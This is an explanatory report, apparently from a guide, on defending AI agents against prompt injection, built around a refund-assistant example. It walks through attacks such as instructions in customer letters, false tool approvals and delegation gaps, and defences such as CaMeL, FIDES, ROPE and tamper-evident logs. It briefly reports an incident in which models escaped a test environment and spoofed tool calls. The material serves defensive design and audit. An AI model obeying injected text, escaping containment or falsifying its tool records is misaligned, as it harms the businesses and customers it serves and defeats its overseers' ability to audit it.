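AG means "at every point on every path", and the rest forbids a payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows that path to the planner, which can try to repair the program. CaMeLoT approximates loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. For the retailer, such a check could confirm that every path to a payment passes through the approval tool, but not that the tool's answer will be true.

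### FIDES: labels for trust and secrecy

Microsoft's FIDES lets the planner work one step at a time instead of writing a complete program first. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists the people who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read it. For example, if Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev another, a summary of the two is for

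{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ben, Carla, Dev} = {Ben, Carla}

Software checks the labels before each tool call. An action with consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted influenced it, and data may go only to people on its list of permitted readers.

Under these rules, an ordinary agent can do nothing important once it has read a single outside email, because its whole context then counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the planner and storing them under a name, as Willison suggested, while leaving trusted results visible. The planner can also have a quarantined model answer a restricted question about the hidden text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an attacker's instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to act on it.

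Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, leaving out the restricted answers because few tasks needed them. The last column counts the attacks they judged successful after checking AgentDojo's results by hand.

| Setup | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
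| Ordinary agent, with rules | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES, no rules | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES, with rules | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The rules stopped every attack, even on the ordinary agent. Under those rules, FIDES was more useful than the ordinary agent, by about 8 points on average with GPT-4o and 16 with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are old, and a current one would probably handle the stored names better.

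### Four conditions for an agent to do what the user intended

Qu and colleagues compare an agent to a compiler, the software that translates a program into machine instructions. Just as a correct compiler preserves the program's meaning, a secure agent should preserve the user's intention when it turns a request into actions. They divide this requirement into four conditions and argue that an agent meeting all four is secure, because it can go wrong only while reasoning, constructing an action or carrying one out.

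| Condition | Requirement | A violation in the refund case | CaMeL's protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action traces back to an authorised instruction | The assistant pays because the letter contains an order to pay | Full |
| Data flow integrity | Values reach only the places that their origin allows | The refund goes to an account number from a stranger's email | Full |
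| Judgement integrity | Irrelevant content does not sway a decision | Flattery in the letter makes weak evidence of a fault look strong | None |
| Tool integrity | Each tool does only what its description states | The approval tool also copies customer records to its maker | None |

They did not rate FIDES in the same way, but they name it alongside CaMeL as a design that can enforce instruction integrity, and they cite its labels as a way to enforce data flow integrity. Willison's original split achieves only instruction integrity, because nothing in it checks the values. CaMeL's rating of "full" assumes a single agent, trustworthy tools and correctly written policies.

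Judgement integrity has a precise definition. Let *q* be the request, *d* the untrusted material and *J*(*q*, *d*) the agent's decision. Let δ be an addition to the material that would not change the correct answer. Then the condition is

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

for every such δ, where ⊕ means adding it to the material. No existing technique guarantees this. An agent that assesses a claim has to read the claim, so a designer can't protect its judgement by hiding the text.

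To protect tool integrity, a company can inspect a tool's code before installing it and run it in a sandbox that limits its access to files and the network. A malicious tool can still misuse the access the sandbox allows. For example, an approval tool can return a false "approved" without any extra permissions.

### Wrong values and documents that must be obeyed

Even with separation, untrusted content can also corrupt the result of a planned step. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an email can lead a quarantined model to produce a blank or misleading summary. FIDES will deliver that summary if the policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message. The message then goes to the correct recipient and leaks no secret, but its content is wrong.

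False data can also determine which part of a legitimate plan the agent carries out. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer's screen, calls this branch steering. For example, a refund plan might be to pay if the tool returns "approved" and otherwise to hold. A false "approved" triggers payment without adding a step to the plan, so a design that protects only the plan can't detect the problem.

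The opposite problem occurs when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a document. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and do precisely what it says. FIDES blocks this kind of task because reading the file makes the context untrusted, and FIDES does not let the agent schedule a payment from an untrusted context. Costa and colleagues classify 43.8% of the banking tasks as ones in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

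Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo tests show why blocking is tempting. With no defence, their rewritten attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 32.3% of cases when the user had specified everything, 60.5% when the agent had to find a detail such as an amount, and 79.2% when the user left the choice of action to a document. When the agent is supposed to follow a document, an attacker's instruction is hard to distinguish from the rest of the text.

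*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read everything and choose its own steps, but checks where the sensitive values in each action came from. Before the agent starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and other trusted information, then chooses a rule for each sensitive field. The rule may accept only values from the request itself, or also values from a protected record or an authenticated source that the user named. Ordinary software then blocks any payment whose recipient does not appear in an accepted source. For example, if the user asks the agent to follow Alice's email, the software accepts an account number from an authenticated message from Alice but rejects one from a message that merely uses her name.

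On AgentDyn, a test with more open-ended tasks than AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE and 46.7% without a defence. With ROPE, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time. Attack success rates for the same model were higher in the separate AutoDojo tests: 2.9% on AgentDyn and 11.4% on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. ROPE's guarantee covers only the fields that have such a rule, and a rule that is too loose can let attacks through. ROPE also can't help if Alice's account is compromised or she is mistaken.

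### Keeping origin labels attached

All these checks depend on an accurate record of where each value came from. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) found that harnesses can lose a text's true origin when they rebuild the context.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a related gap between agents that CaMeL protected individually. When one agent delegates work to another, the receiving agent treats the message as a request from its user, so any text in the message that came from a tool gains the user's authority. The researchers prove that, under mild assumptions, this gap exists in any hierarchy of agents with at least one untrusted tool, however well CaMeL protects each agent.

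The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner sees only the instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, the change lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

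The retailer needs the same protection wherever its system makes new text from old. A cautious rule gives the new text the least trusted origin among its sources. If a higher number means less trust, and *o*(*x*) is the number for text *x*, then text *y* made from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ has

*o*(*y*) = max(*o*(*x*₁), …, *o*(*x*ₙ))

Suppose the customer's letter contains the sentence "Your manager approved this by phone." A model summarises the letter as "Refund approved by manager, by phone" and saves the summary to memory. A week later, another agent retrieves the summary and passes it to the agent that handles payments. By then nothing in the wording shows that the claim came from the customer. The label therefore has to stay with the text through the summary, the memory store and the hand-off, and the harness has to deliver both. In the memory systems that Shen and colleagues tested, revoked policies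 lost their status in much the same way.

No model should be able to raise a label. If software later finds the manager's approval in the approval system, it should store the approval as a new record with its own origin and leave the customer's claim unchanged. Trusted records also need protection, because if an agent can copy an account number from an email into the customer's profile, the number will look like a trusted record the next day. ROPE therefore requires that every value written to a trusted record comes from the platform itself or has passed the origin check.

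### Least privilege and limits on outgoing data

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its job requires. The refund assistant needs to read one customer's orders and propose a refund. It doesn't need to search every mailbox or change a customer's bank details. An injected instruction can't make the assistant use a tool it doesn't have.

Broad limits like these are easy to set for a narrow job, but choosing permissions for each request is harder. One defence in the AutoDojo tests, Progent, restricts an agent's tool calls to those that seem necessary for the user's request. With Progent, GPT-4o-mini's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks fell from 66.7% to 63.2%, and attack success fell from 52.4% to 7.7%. On AgentDyn's more open-ended tasks, completion fell from 46.7% to 6.7%. When the necessary steps become clear only during the work, permissions set too tightly at the start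 prevent the agent from finishing.

A company can also restrict where data may go, as ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode does. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for organisations with high security needs, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June. It turns off agent mode and deep research and limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also stops ChatGPT from retrieving images from the web, which blocks the kind of route involved in one of the ReLeak flaws.

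OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* lists the setting's limits. Injections can still appear in an uploaded file or a stored page and cause a wrong answer. In company-managed workspaces, the setting does not automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against letting an app write anything that an outsider might be able to see. The setting also does not affect network access in Codex.

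Lockdown Mode is meant to prevent data theft. Blocking outgoing traffic would not stop the €840 refund, because the assistant issues it through a tool the retailer has deliberately allowed.

### Asking a person

The system can ask a person to confirm an action when a rule can't settle the case, but people may stop paying attention if it asks too often. Costa and colleagues warn of this confirmation fatigue and of attackers who trick the person into agreeing, but they don't measure how often people approve harmful requests.

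The number of confirmation requests is at least easy to control. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month and the assistant makes six tool calls for each. If staff had to confirm every call, they would get 60,000 confirmation requests a month, nearly all for harmless steps such as looking up an order. Requiring confirmation only for refunds above €500 would reduce that to 600, assuming there are 600 such refunds a month.

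The retailer can measure managers' fatigue by adding test refunds that they ought to reject and that cannot release money. If managers approve 4 out of 20, they are missing about a fifth of bad refunds, although 20 cases give only a rough estimate. Repeating the test at busy times would show whether workload makes the problem worse.

An agent can also become much more susceptible to injection while it is seeking clarification, according to ASPI, a study cited in Ma and colleagues' AutoDojo paper. This is another reason for the harness, not the assistant, to question the manager. The harness should accept an answer only from the manager's authenticated account.

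### A payment rule for the €840 refund

CaMeL, FIDES and ROPE all treat the user as trusted. That suits an employee with a personal assistant, but the user of the refund assistant is a customer who wants money. If the retailer installed ROPE unchanged, an account number the customer typed into the chat would count as coming from a trusted source.

The retailer should treat the customer's messages as data for this purpose and write the plan itself. Refunds follow much the same steps each time, so a fixed program can look up the order, have a quarantined model read the letter and apply the policy. Separation reduces usefulness less here than in AgentDojo, where the agent has to work out a new plan for every request.

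The last step is a rule in the payment software. Let *a* be the refund requested, *s* the total already refunded on the order and *p* the price paid. Let *k* be the account proposed for the refund and *k*₀ the account that paid. *L* is the limit without a manager's approval, and *A* is true if the approval system holds an approval for this refund number and amount. The software pays only if

*k* = *k*₀ and *s* + *a* ≤ *p* and (*s* + *a* ≤ *L* or *A*)

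The assistant supplies the refund number, the amount and the proposed account. The software looks up everything else, so nothing the assistant writes can change the limit or create an approval. Including *s* prevents the assistant from splitting €840 into two payments of €420, each of which would be under the limit.

| Fault | What the rule finds | Does it stop the payment? |
|---|---|---|
| The letter contains an instruction to pay | €840 is above €500 and there is no approval | Yes |
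| The search returns the 2024 policy | €840 is above €500 if the software looks up the current limit, but below €1,000 if it takes the limit from the assistant | Only if it looks up the limit itself |
| The approval tool returns a false "approved" | €840 is above €500, but an approval appears to exist | No, if the software relies on the same tool |

The rule is most effective against the injected instruction, because even an assistant that accepts everything in the letter cannot make the payment. It protects against the old policy only if the limit *L* in the software is up to date. If nobody changed that figure from €1,000 to €500 on 1 January 2026, the software will keep applying the superseded limit. The software should therefore read *L* from the record of policies in force, not from a number written into the code.

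Having the software look up *A* itself helps against the false approval only if the assistant misread the reply or asked about a different refund. If the approval database is wrong, the retailer still needs the independent second source described earlier.

Refunds below €500 also remain exposed to fraud. A customer may persuade the assistant that a working €440 appliance arrived broken, and the refund will still meet every condition of the rule. The retailer can limit this loss by requiring a manager's approval once a customer's refunds pass €500 in a month, though a fraudster may avoid this limit by opening several accounts.

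Testing the rule is much easier than testing the assistant. The retailer can call the payment software without a model and request a refund of €840 with and without an approval, one of €440, two of €420, and one to a different bank account. One run of each test is enough as long as the code and records stay the same, because the software will return the same result.

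## Preserving evidence of an attack

The payment rule still allows some wrong refunds, such as one based on a forged approval. The retailer may discover such a refund weeks later, and the €840 ledger entry will not show which fault caused it. An investigator needs the text the assistant worked from, which may be lost when the conversation ends unless someone has set up the harness to keep it.

### What to keep

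Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do. They point out that even a correct answer does not show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified. To tell the three faults in the refund case apart, the retailer needs these records:

| Record | Use in the €840 case |
|---|---|
| Exact context sent for each model call | Shows whether the letter's instruction or the 2024 policy reached the model |
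| Role and origin label of each piece of text | Shows whether the harness presented the letter as data or as the customer's own message |
| Identifier, version and hash of each retrieved document | Identifies the policy even if somebody has since edited the page |
| Raw tool requests and replies | Show whether the assistant asked about the right refund and what the tool returned |
| Model requested, model used, settings and harness version | Allow a fair comparison with later tests |
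| Permissions in force | Show what the assistant was able to do |
| Approvals, including what the approver saw | Show whether a manager approved this refund or confirmed a misleading message |
| Actions as carried out, and their results | Reveal a payment that the assistant said it had held |
| Times from synchronised clocks | Show whether the approval came before the payment and which policy applied |

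Logs need separate fields for the model requested and the model used because a provider can answer a request for a general model name with a specific dated version. Kainan and Hershman (2026) include both fields in the log format in *Agentic process evidence*.

The harness sends the whole context again at each step, but each version begins with a copy of the last. The retailer can therefore preserve every context by storing each addition once, along with a hash of the full text sent. It also needs to save a complete copy just before the harness shortens a long conversation, because the shorter version replaces the original wording.

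### Transcripts, explanations and replays

A customer's chat transcript leaves out the system prompt, the retrieved policy and the tool's reply, which is where most faults could have occurred. A full transcript from the harness is much better but can still mislead. Kainan and Hershman describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped an isolated test and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. An independent review found tool-call spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The retailer should therefore compare the assistant's record of a tool call with the tool's own log.

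Asking the assistant why it paid is even less reliable. The model has no stored record of its earlier computation, so it writes a plausible new answer from the context. If the hostile letter is still in that context, it can influence the explanation too.

The reasoning the model wrote before acting is more useful, though designers of agent logs disagree about keeping it. Kainan and Hershman record it in full. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging standard, allows only a hash of it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns and some providers may forbid customers to log it. The retailer should probably keep it where its contract allows, since models often mention doubts in their reasoning that they never tell the user. It should treat the reasoning as a lead rather than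 as proof.

Rerunning a request cannot replace the original record either. A hosted model may have changed or been withdrawn, and the provider may add text that the retailer never sees. Models also choose words partly at random. Some providers accept a seed, a number meant to fix those choices, but OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says only that reusing a seed makes the same result more likely.

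Suppose the assistant wrongly pays in 12% of runs with a given context, as it did with the original prompt in the invented test above. A single replay would then look correct 88% of the time. Ten independent replays would all look correct about 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰), and an investigator might then wrongly conclude that the assistant was not at fault.

### A log that reveals later changes

An administrator can edit an ordinary log file without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. Let *r*(*i*) be record number *i* and *H* a hash function such as SHA-256. Beside each record, the log stores

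*h*(*i*) = *H*(*h*(*i* − 1), *r*(*i*))

starting from an agreed value *h*(0). Each hash depends on the record beside it and, through the previous hash, on every earlier record.

A toy hash function shows how this works. It starts from 0 and, for each new record, multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the record's number, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The assistant looks up the €500 limit, receives "not approved" from the approval tool (written as 0) and pays €840 anyway. A month later, an employee changes the second record to "approved" (written as 1) to hide the mistake.

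| Record | Number | Hash stored at the time | Hash recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit without approval | 500 | 15 | 15 |
| Approval tool's reply | 0, changed to 1 | 77 | 78 |
| Payment | 840 | 26 | 57 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 78 where the log has 77. If the employee has also changed 77 to 78, the third hash no longer matches. If the employee changes the third hash too, all three records agree again, and only someone who kept the number 26 elsewhere can detect the change. Because this function is so small, unlike SHA-256, a forger could also invent a different record with the same hash.

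In Sharif's draft and Agent Flight Recorder, each record instead contains the hash of the record before it, so the newest record has no protection until another one follows or the software stores its hash somewhere else.

### What the chain cannot show

A chain covers only the events that reach it. If the harness can call the payment tool without going through the logging software, the chain will be intact but will omit those calls. An empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

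The retailer can look for gaps in the log by comparing it with another system's records. If the payment ledger shows 1,000 refunds and the log shows 998, the retailer has two payments to investigate. A better safeguard is for the payment software to block each payment until the log has stored a record of the decision. Under Sharif's draft, a record must precede any payment by a high-risk system, and another should follow with the result. The draft also recommends, for all but the lowest levels of trust, that a separate component write the records, because an agent that logs its own actions could omit some.

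A record can also be false when it enters the log. The chain will preserve a false "approved" unchanged, and signing a log or a tool's reply does not make its contents true.

Finally, the log's owner can rewrite the entire chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues' software took about 48 microseconds to record an event in tests. At that speed, the owner could recalculate a chain of 100,000 records in about five seconds.

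### Anchoring and separate custody

Anchoring means regularly giving the latest hash to someone outside the owner's control. In the example, if an outside auditor had received the number 26 on the day of the payment, the retailer could not later present a chain ending in 57 as the original.

Bindschaedler and colleagues compare several kinds of anchor. A company can sign the hash and deliver it to the other party, send it to a timestamping authority, or add it to a transparency log, which is a list that accepts new entries and makes changes to old ones detectable. These options are cheap, but everyone has to trust the signing key, the authority or the operator of the list. With a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls, the parties don't have to agree on one of these in advance.

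Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. A blockchain makes sense mainly for disputes between organisations that have not agreed on a neutral party. The retailer can probably use a timestamping authority, since it can choose one with its auditor before anything goes wrong.

An anchor can reveal that somebody replaced the log, but it cannot restore the original. The retailer therefore also needs to copy each record immediately to storage that the assistant's administrators cannot change. The retailer's auditor could control that storage.

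Neither measure makes records trustworthy if an attacker already controls the machine that writes them. Records made since the last anchor can also be rewritten unless a separate copy exists. The outside party should watch for late anchors, because an owner could delay one to gain time to alter records.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Agent Flight Recorder, published in September 2026, combines these measures and adds a record format for agents. Each record has eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the action that actually ran, its effects, the sources in the context, the software versions, and any delegation from another agent. Recording the proposed action separately from the one that ran is useful because the harness may have changed or blocked what the model requested.

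The recorder chains the records and groups them into batches, of 100 in most of the tests. It hashes the records in a batch, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one number, *M*, remains. This structure is a Merkle tree. An auditor can use it to check that one record belongs to a batch of 100 with only seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 records. The recorder links batch *t* to the one before it by calculating

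*R*(*t*) = *H*(*M*(*t*) ∥ *R*(*t* − 1))

where ∥ means joining the values end to end. Only *R*(*t*) and a link to the previous value go to the blockchain, so the public ledger contains no customer data.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten positions, including the last two, and added one layer of protection at a time:

| Tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | With outside anchor |
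|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a record | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder records | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Present a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the final record, and only the outside anchor revealed a second version of the log. No layer raised a false alarm. The 100% results are unsurprising, because a changed record is practically certain to have a different hash. They show that the software works, but not how it would perform against a real intruder who also stops the recorder.

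With every layer on, the recorder typically took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. About one event in a hundred took around 30 milliseconds because it closed a batch and signed the anchor. These delays are negligible compared with a model's response time. When the researchers replayed 38 events from real programming agents, the added delay was even smaller.

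Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Both figures use measured computing work but assumed prices. If the retailer's assistant makes 60,000 tool calls a month, a batch of 100 takes about 72 minutes to fill, which gives an attacker plenty of time to rewrite records that haven't been anchored yet. Anchoring every five minutes instead would require about 8,600 anchors a month and cost roughly $20 on the cheaper network.

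The structured fields also made searches more precise. In a simulated injection, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only the relevant record. But Bindschaedler and colleagues planted the failures, wrote the questions and compared their system with plain text logs rather than a mature product. An investigator who did not know what to look for would probably find the task harder.

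### Two proposed formats

No single standard for agent logs has won general acceptance. Sharif's draft and OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are two of the main candidates, but they serve different purposes:

| | Sharif's draft | OpenTelemetry's conventions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Audit | Monitoring and debugging |
| Prompts and answers | Hashes only, with any raw text in a separate system | Not recorded unless the operator opts in |
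| Tool requests and results | Hashes | Names and identifiers, with contents only if the operator opts in |
| Protection against changes | Hash chain, with optional signatures and outside timestamps | None specified |
| Status | Individual draft that expires on 19 February 2027 | In development, with no official release by 21 August 2026 |

Sharif submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards and lets anyone submit a draft. When Sharif filed the first version in March, the IETF listed it as an individual document that had no stream, meaning a formal route to publication. The August version is still a work in progress, so a supplier that advertises compliance with it is not complying with an IETF standard. A separate IETF draft focuses on linking a user's intention to the chain of agents that act on it.

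OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, is much more widely used. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that in October Anthropic began a public beta that exports agents' activity in OpenTelemetry's format. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described tests in which agents did much of the work of adding the conventions to other software. The conventions are still changing, so an auditor should record which version a system uses. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the software vendor TrueFoundry's blog, the project moved them to a separate repository in June. The old page, OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only points there.

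With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the retailer would know that the assistant called the approval tool at a certain time, but not what the tool returned. Opting in to recording content may not be enough. The format for retrieved documents specifies an identifier and a relevance score but not a version, so both refund policies could appear under the same identifier. Software may also shorten long messages, which could remove the sentence that matters.

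OpenTelemetry recommends that live systems store sensitive content separately and put a reference to it in the monitoring record. The retailer could do this and also chain and anchor hashes of the stored content. Sharif's draft also needs such a store, because investigators cannot recover a letter's text from the hash used to confirm that it is genuine.

### The day of the incident

Suppose a manager notices that the assistant has paid €840 without approval. The retailer should first prevent another payment by withdrawing the assistant's access to the payment tool and holding any queued refunds. The retailer should not switch off the server, because that could erase the context from memory. Staff should also not question the assistant in the same conversation, because new messages would alter the context.

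The retailer then copies data that is likely to disappear soon, including the current context, pending tool calls, temporary files and cached search results. It also copies the search index and the assistant's memory and suspends automatic deletion, because an overnight update could remove the old policy that caused the error. The model provider may delete its records on a schedule, so the retailer should ask the provider to preserve them that same day.

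The retailer next preserves the original letter as it arrived, the policy file, the tool's logs and the approval database. It makes these originals read-only where it can and works from copies. An employee calculates a SHA-256 hash of each original and each copy, checks that each copy's hash matches its original's, and sends the list of hashes to somebody outside the team. If a dispute arises a year later, anyone can use the list to check whether a copy has changed.

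A custody record lists who collected each item, when, from which system and with what hash. Each later transfer adds an entry naming both people. Without this record, a customer or insurer could reasonably ask whether somebody swapped the file after it left the server and before it reached the investigator.

The retailer also has to keep the suspect letter away from other models. Emailing it to colleagues would put it in several mailboxes, where an assistant such as Copilot might retrieve it, as happened in the EchoLeak tests. Pasting it into a support ticket or a monitoring tool with a built-in assistant creates the same risk. The retailer should keep the letter in an encrypted archive that no search index covers, and refer to it elsewhere by its number. If investigators want a model to analyse it, they should use one with no tools and no access to company data. Once the retailer has copies,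 it should also remove the letter and any summaries of it from live search and memory. If other agents share that memory, it should do this right after stopping the payments.

### Privacy and deletion

The most useful evidence is often personal data. The context may include the customer's name, address and purchases, and the letter may mention an illness. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Article 17 gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances, with an exception for data that a company needs for legal claims. This exception can justify keeping the file on a disputed refund, but not keeping every customer's conversations indefinitely. The retailer should set a normal deletion date and suspend it only for records connected to a specific incident.

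Deleting a record breaks a hash chain in the same way as tampering. Sharif's draft replaces the deleted record with a marker that includes the original's hash, so that checking software can accept the break. But the chain does not protect the marker's text, so an employee who wanted to hide an attack could delete the evidence and label the deletion a privacy request. The retailer should log every deletion as a new record at the end of the chain, with the reason and the name of the person who authorised it.

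Storing hashes instead of content does not fully solve the privacy problem. Short or predictable content is easy to guess, although Sharif maintains that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the original data. For example, an ordinary computer can hash all one million refund amounts up to €10,000, counted in cents, within seconds and look for a match. Adding a long random secret to the content before hashing prevents this, provided the secret stays out of the log. Sharif's draft does tell companies to treat some hashed records as personal data when handling erasure requests.

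Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt each event's content with a separate key and chain only the fixed-size records, so the chain stays intact when the content becomes unreadable. Deleting one event's key is not enough, because the software can recalculate it from the key for the whole batch. The retailer would also have to destroy or re-encrypt the batch key without losing access to other customers' records. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this always satisfies the GDPR.

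### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide and use these systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The Act does not require hash chains or blockchains.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Sharif's draft still gives the old date, so companies should not plan around that date.

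Sharif recommends keeping logs for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others. A system that scores job applicants' CVs is normally high-risk, while a refund assistant probably is not. A company that runs both could use the same logging software but would need to justify each retention period separately. Six months may be too short for the retailer if its auditors review refunds only once a year, because records of a wrong payment in January would be gone before a December audit.

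## Working out which instruction the system followed

Even with every record intact, an investigator can't simply look up which instruction led the assistant to pay €840. The question combines four others, and the records answer only one of them directly:

| Question | In the refund case | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Which instruction should have governed? | The current policy, which requires a manager's approval | Apply the order of authority and the policy's dates to the records |
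| What did the model see? | Whether the letter, the 2024 policy or a false "approved" was in the context | Read the saved context |
| Where did a value in the action come from? | Which document supplied the amount or the refund number | Search earlier records for the value, and infer the source if several contain it |
| What caused the action? | Whether the assistant would have paid without the letter | Run the decision again with something changed |

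Identifying the governing instruction takes judgement, but two reviewers who apply the same rules to the same dates should usually agree. Finding out why the assistant acted as it did is harder, because a record of its actions doesn't show what it would have done in other circumstances. An investigator who finds an instruction to pay in a letter may conclude that the assistant obeyed it, when the assistant actually ignored the letter and relied on a false approval.

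### Linking a citation to a record

An operator can have an agent cite its sources before each action, using short identifiers such as "in-3". The citation helps an investigator only if there is a binding, a stored link between the identifier and the exact record it names. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the bindings are missing.

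The study used saved runs of GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. Before each tool call, the agent had to explain the action and list the inputs it was based on. A fixed rule picked one action from each run and one value in that action, such as the recipient's account number. The rule ignored whether an attack had succeeded. Of 96 candidate runs, half with an injected instruction, 64 gave a usable case.

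For a value *s* in an action *a*, Yun and colleagues define two sets:

*H*(*s*, *a*) = the external records from before *a* that contain *s*

*J*(*s*, *a*) = *H*(*s*, *a*) ∩ the records that the agent cited for *a*

*H* lists possible sources, which anyone can find by searching for the exact text. *J* keeps only those that the agent also cited. In one case, the agent read a file containing a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and cited "in-3". *H* contains the file. If the bindings show that in-3 is the file, *J* contains it too. Without the bindings, in-3 could equally be the user's request, and the investigator should leave the question open.

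Two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the investigator. In 36 cases they could determine *J* without the bindings, for example because the agent had cited nothing. The other 28 cases required the bindings:

| Investigator | Supported findings | Correctly left open | Unsupported findings | Unsupported findings that matched the full record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna, no bindings | 0 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
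| Luna, with bindings | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Sonnet, no bindings | 0 | 2 | 26 | 22 |
| Sonnet, with bindings | 24 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Without bindings, Sonnet found every record containing the value in all 64 cases, so it had no trouble reading the logs. But it also named a cited source in 26 of the 28 cases where the evidence wasn't enough to identify one. Of those 26 answers, 22 were right, but Yun and colleagues needed the full record to know which. A real investigator without the bindings would have 26 equally confident findings and no way to tell which 4 were false.

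The guesses were often right because an agent usually cites the record that contains the value, but in 4 of the 28 cases it had cited no record containing it. An attacker could make such guesses less reliable by putting the same account number in a second document. A second opinion doesn't help much, since Luna and Sonnet made the same unsupported but correct guess in 11 cases.

Across all 64 cases, the bindings raised the number of answers that the evidence justified from 26 to 49 for Sonnet and from 38 to 49 for Luna. Agreement with the full record rose less, from 46 to 49 for Sonnet and from 43 to 49 for Luna. The main benefit, especially for Sonnet, was to turn guesses into findings that someone else could check. Replacing the identifiers with random labels, in case their spelling encouraged guessing, did not consistently help.

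Both models still got 15 of the 64 cases wrong when they were given the bindings. A simple program that searched for the text and looked up the identifiers made no mistakes, with or without the bindings. Without them, it correctly left all 28 cases open. The retailer should therefore use ordinary software for these lookups, even if a model writes the rest of the report.

The study covers only 13 tasks in one simulated bank, and no human investigators took part. A binding also shows only what the agent cited as its basis. The agent may have cited the bill but chosen the account for another reason.

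### What a provenance graph adds

A flat log lists events in time order, while a provenance graph represents each request, document, tool result and action as a point and draws labelled links between them. Wang and colleagues leave out links based on time alone, because a letter that arrived just before a payment did not necessarily influence it. They also distinguish influence from support, because a false approval can cause a payment without justifying it.

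*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph for security audits that links an agent's lasting parts, such as its tools and long-term memory, to its goals, decisions and actions in a particular run. An auditor starts from something suspicious, traces the links backward to its source and forward to its effects, and then checks conditions such as whether the source was trusted.

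In the earlier example, a model summarised a customer's letter and saved the summary to memory. The log of the later refund would show only that an agent had read a note from memory. A graph can link that note to the letter, and tracing forward from the letter will find every other refund that depended on the note. Finding those refunds is probably the best reason to build a graph, because searching the log for the disputed refund's number would not reveal them.

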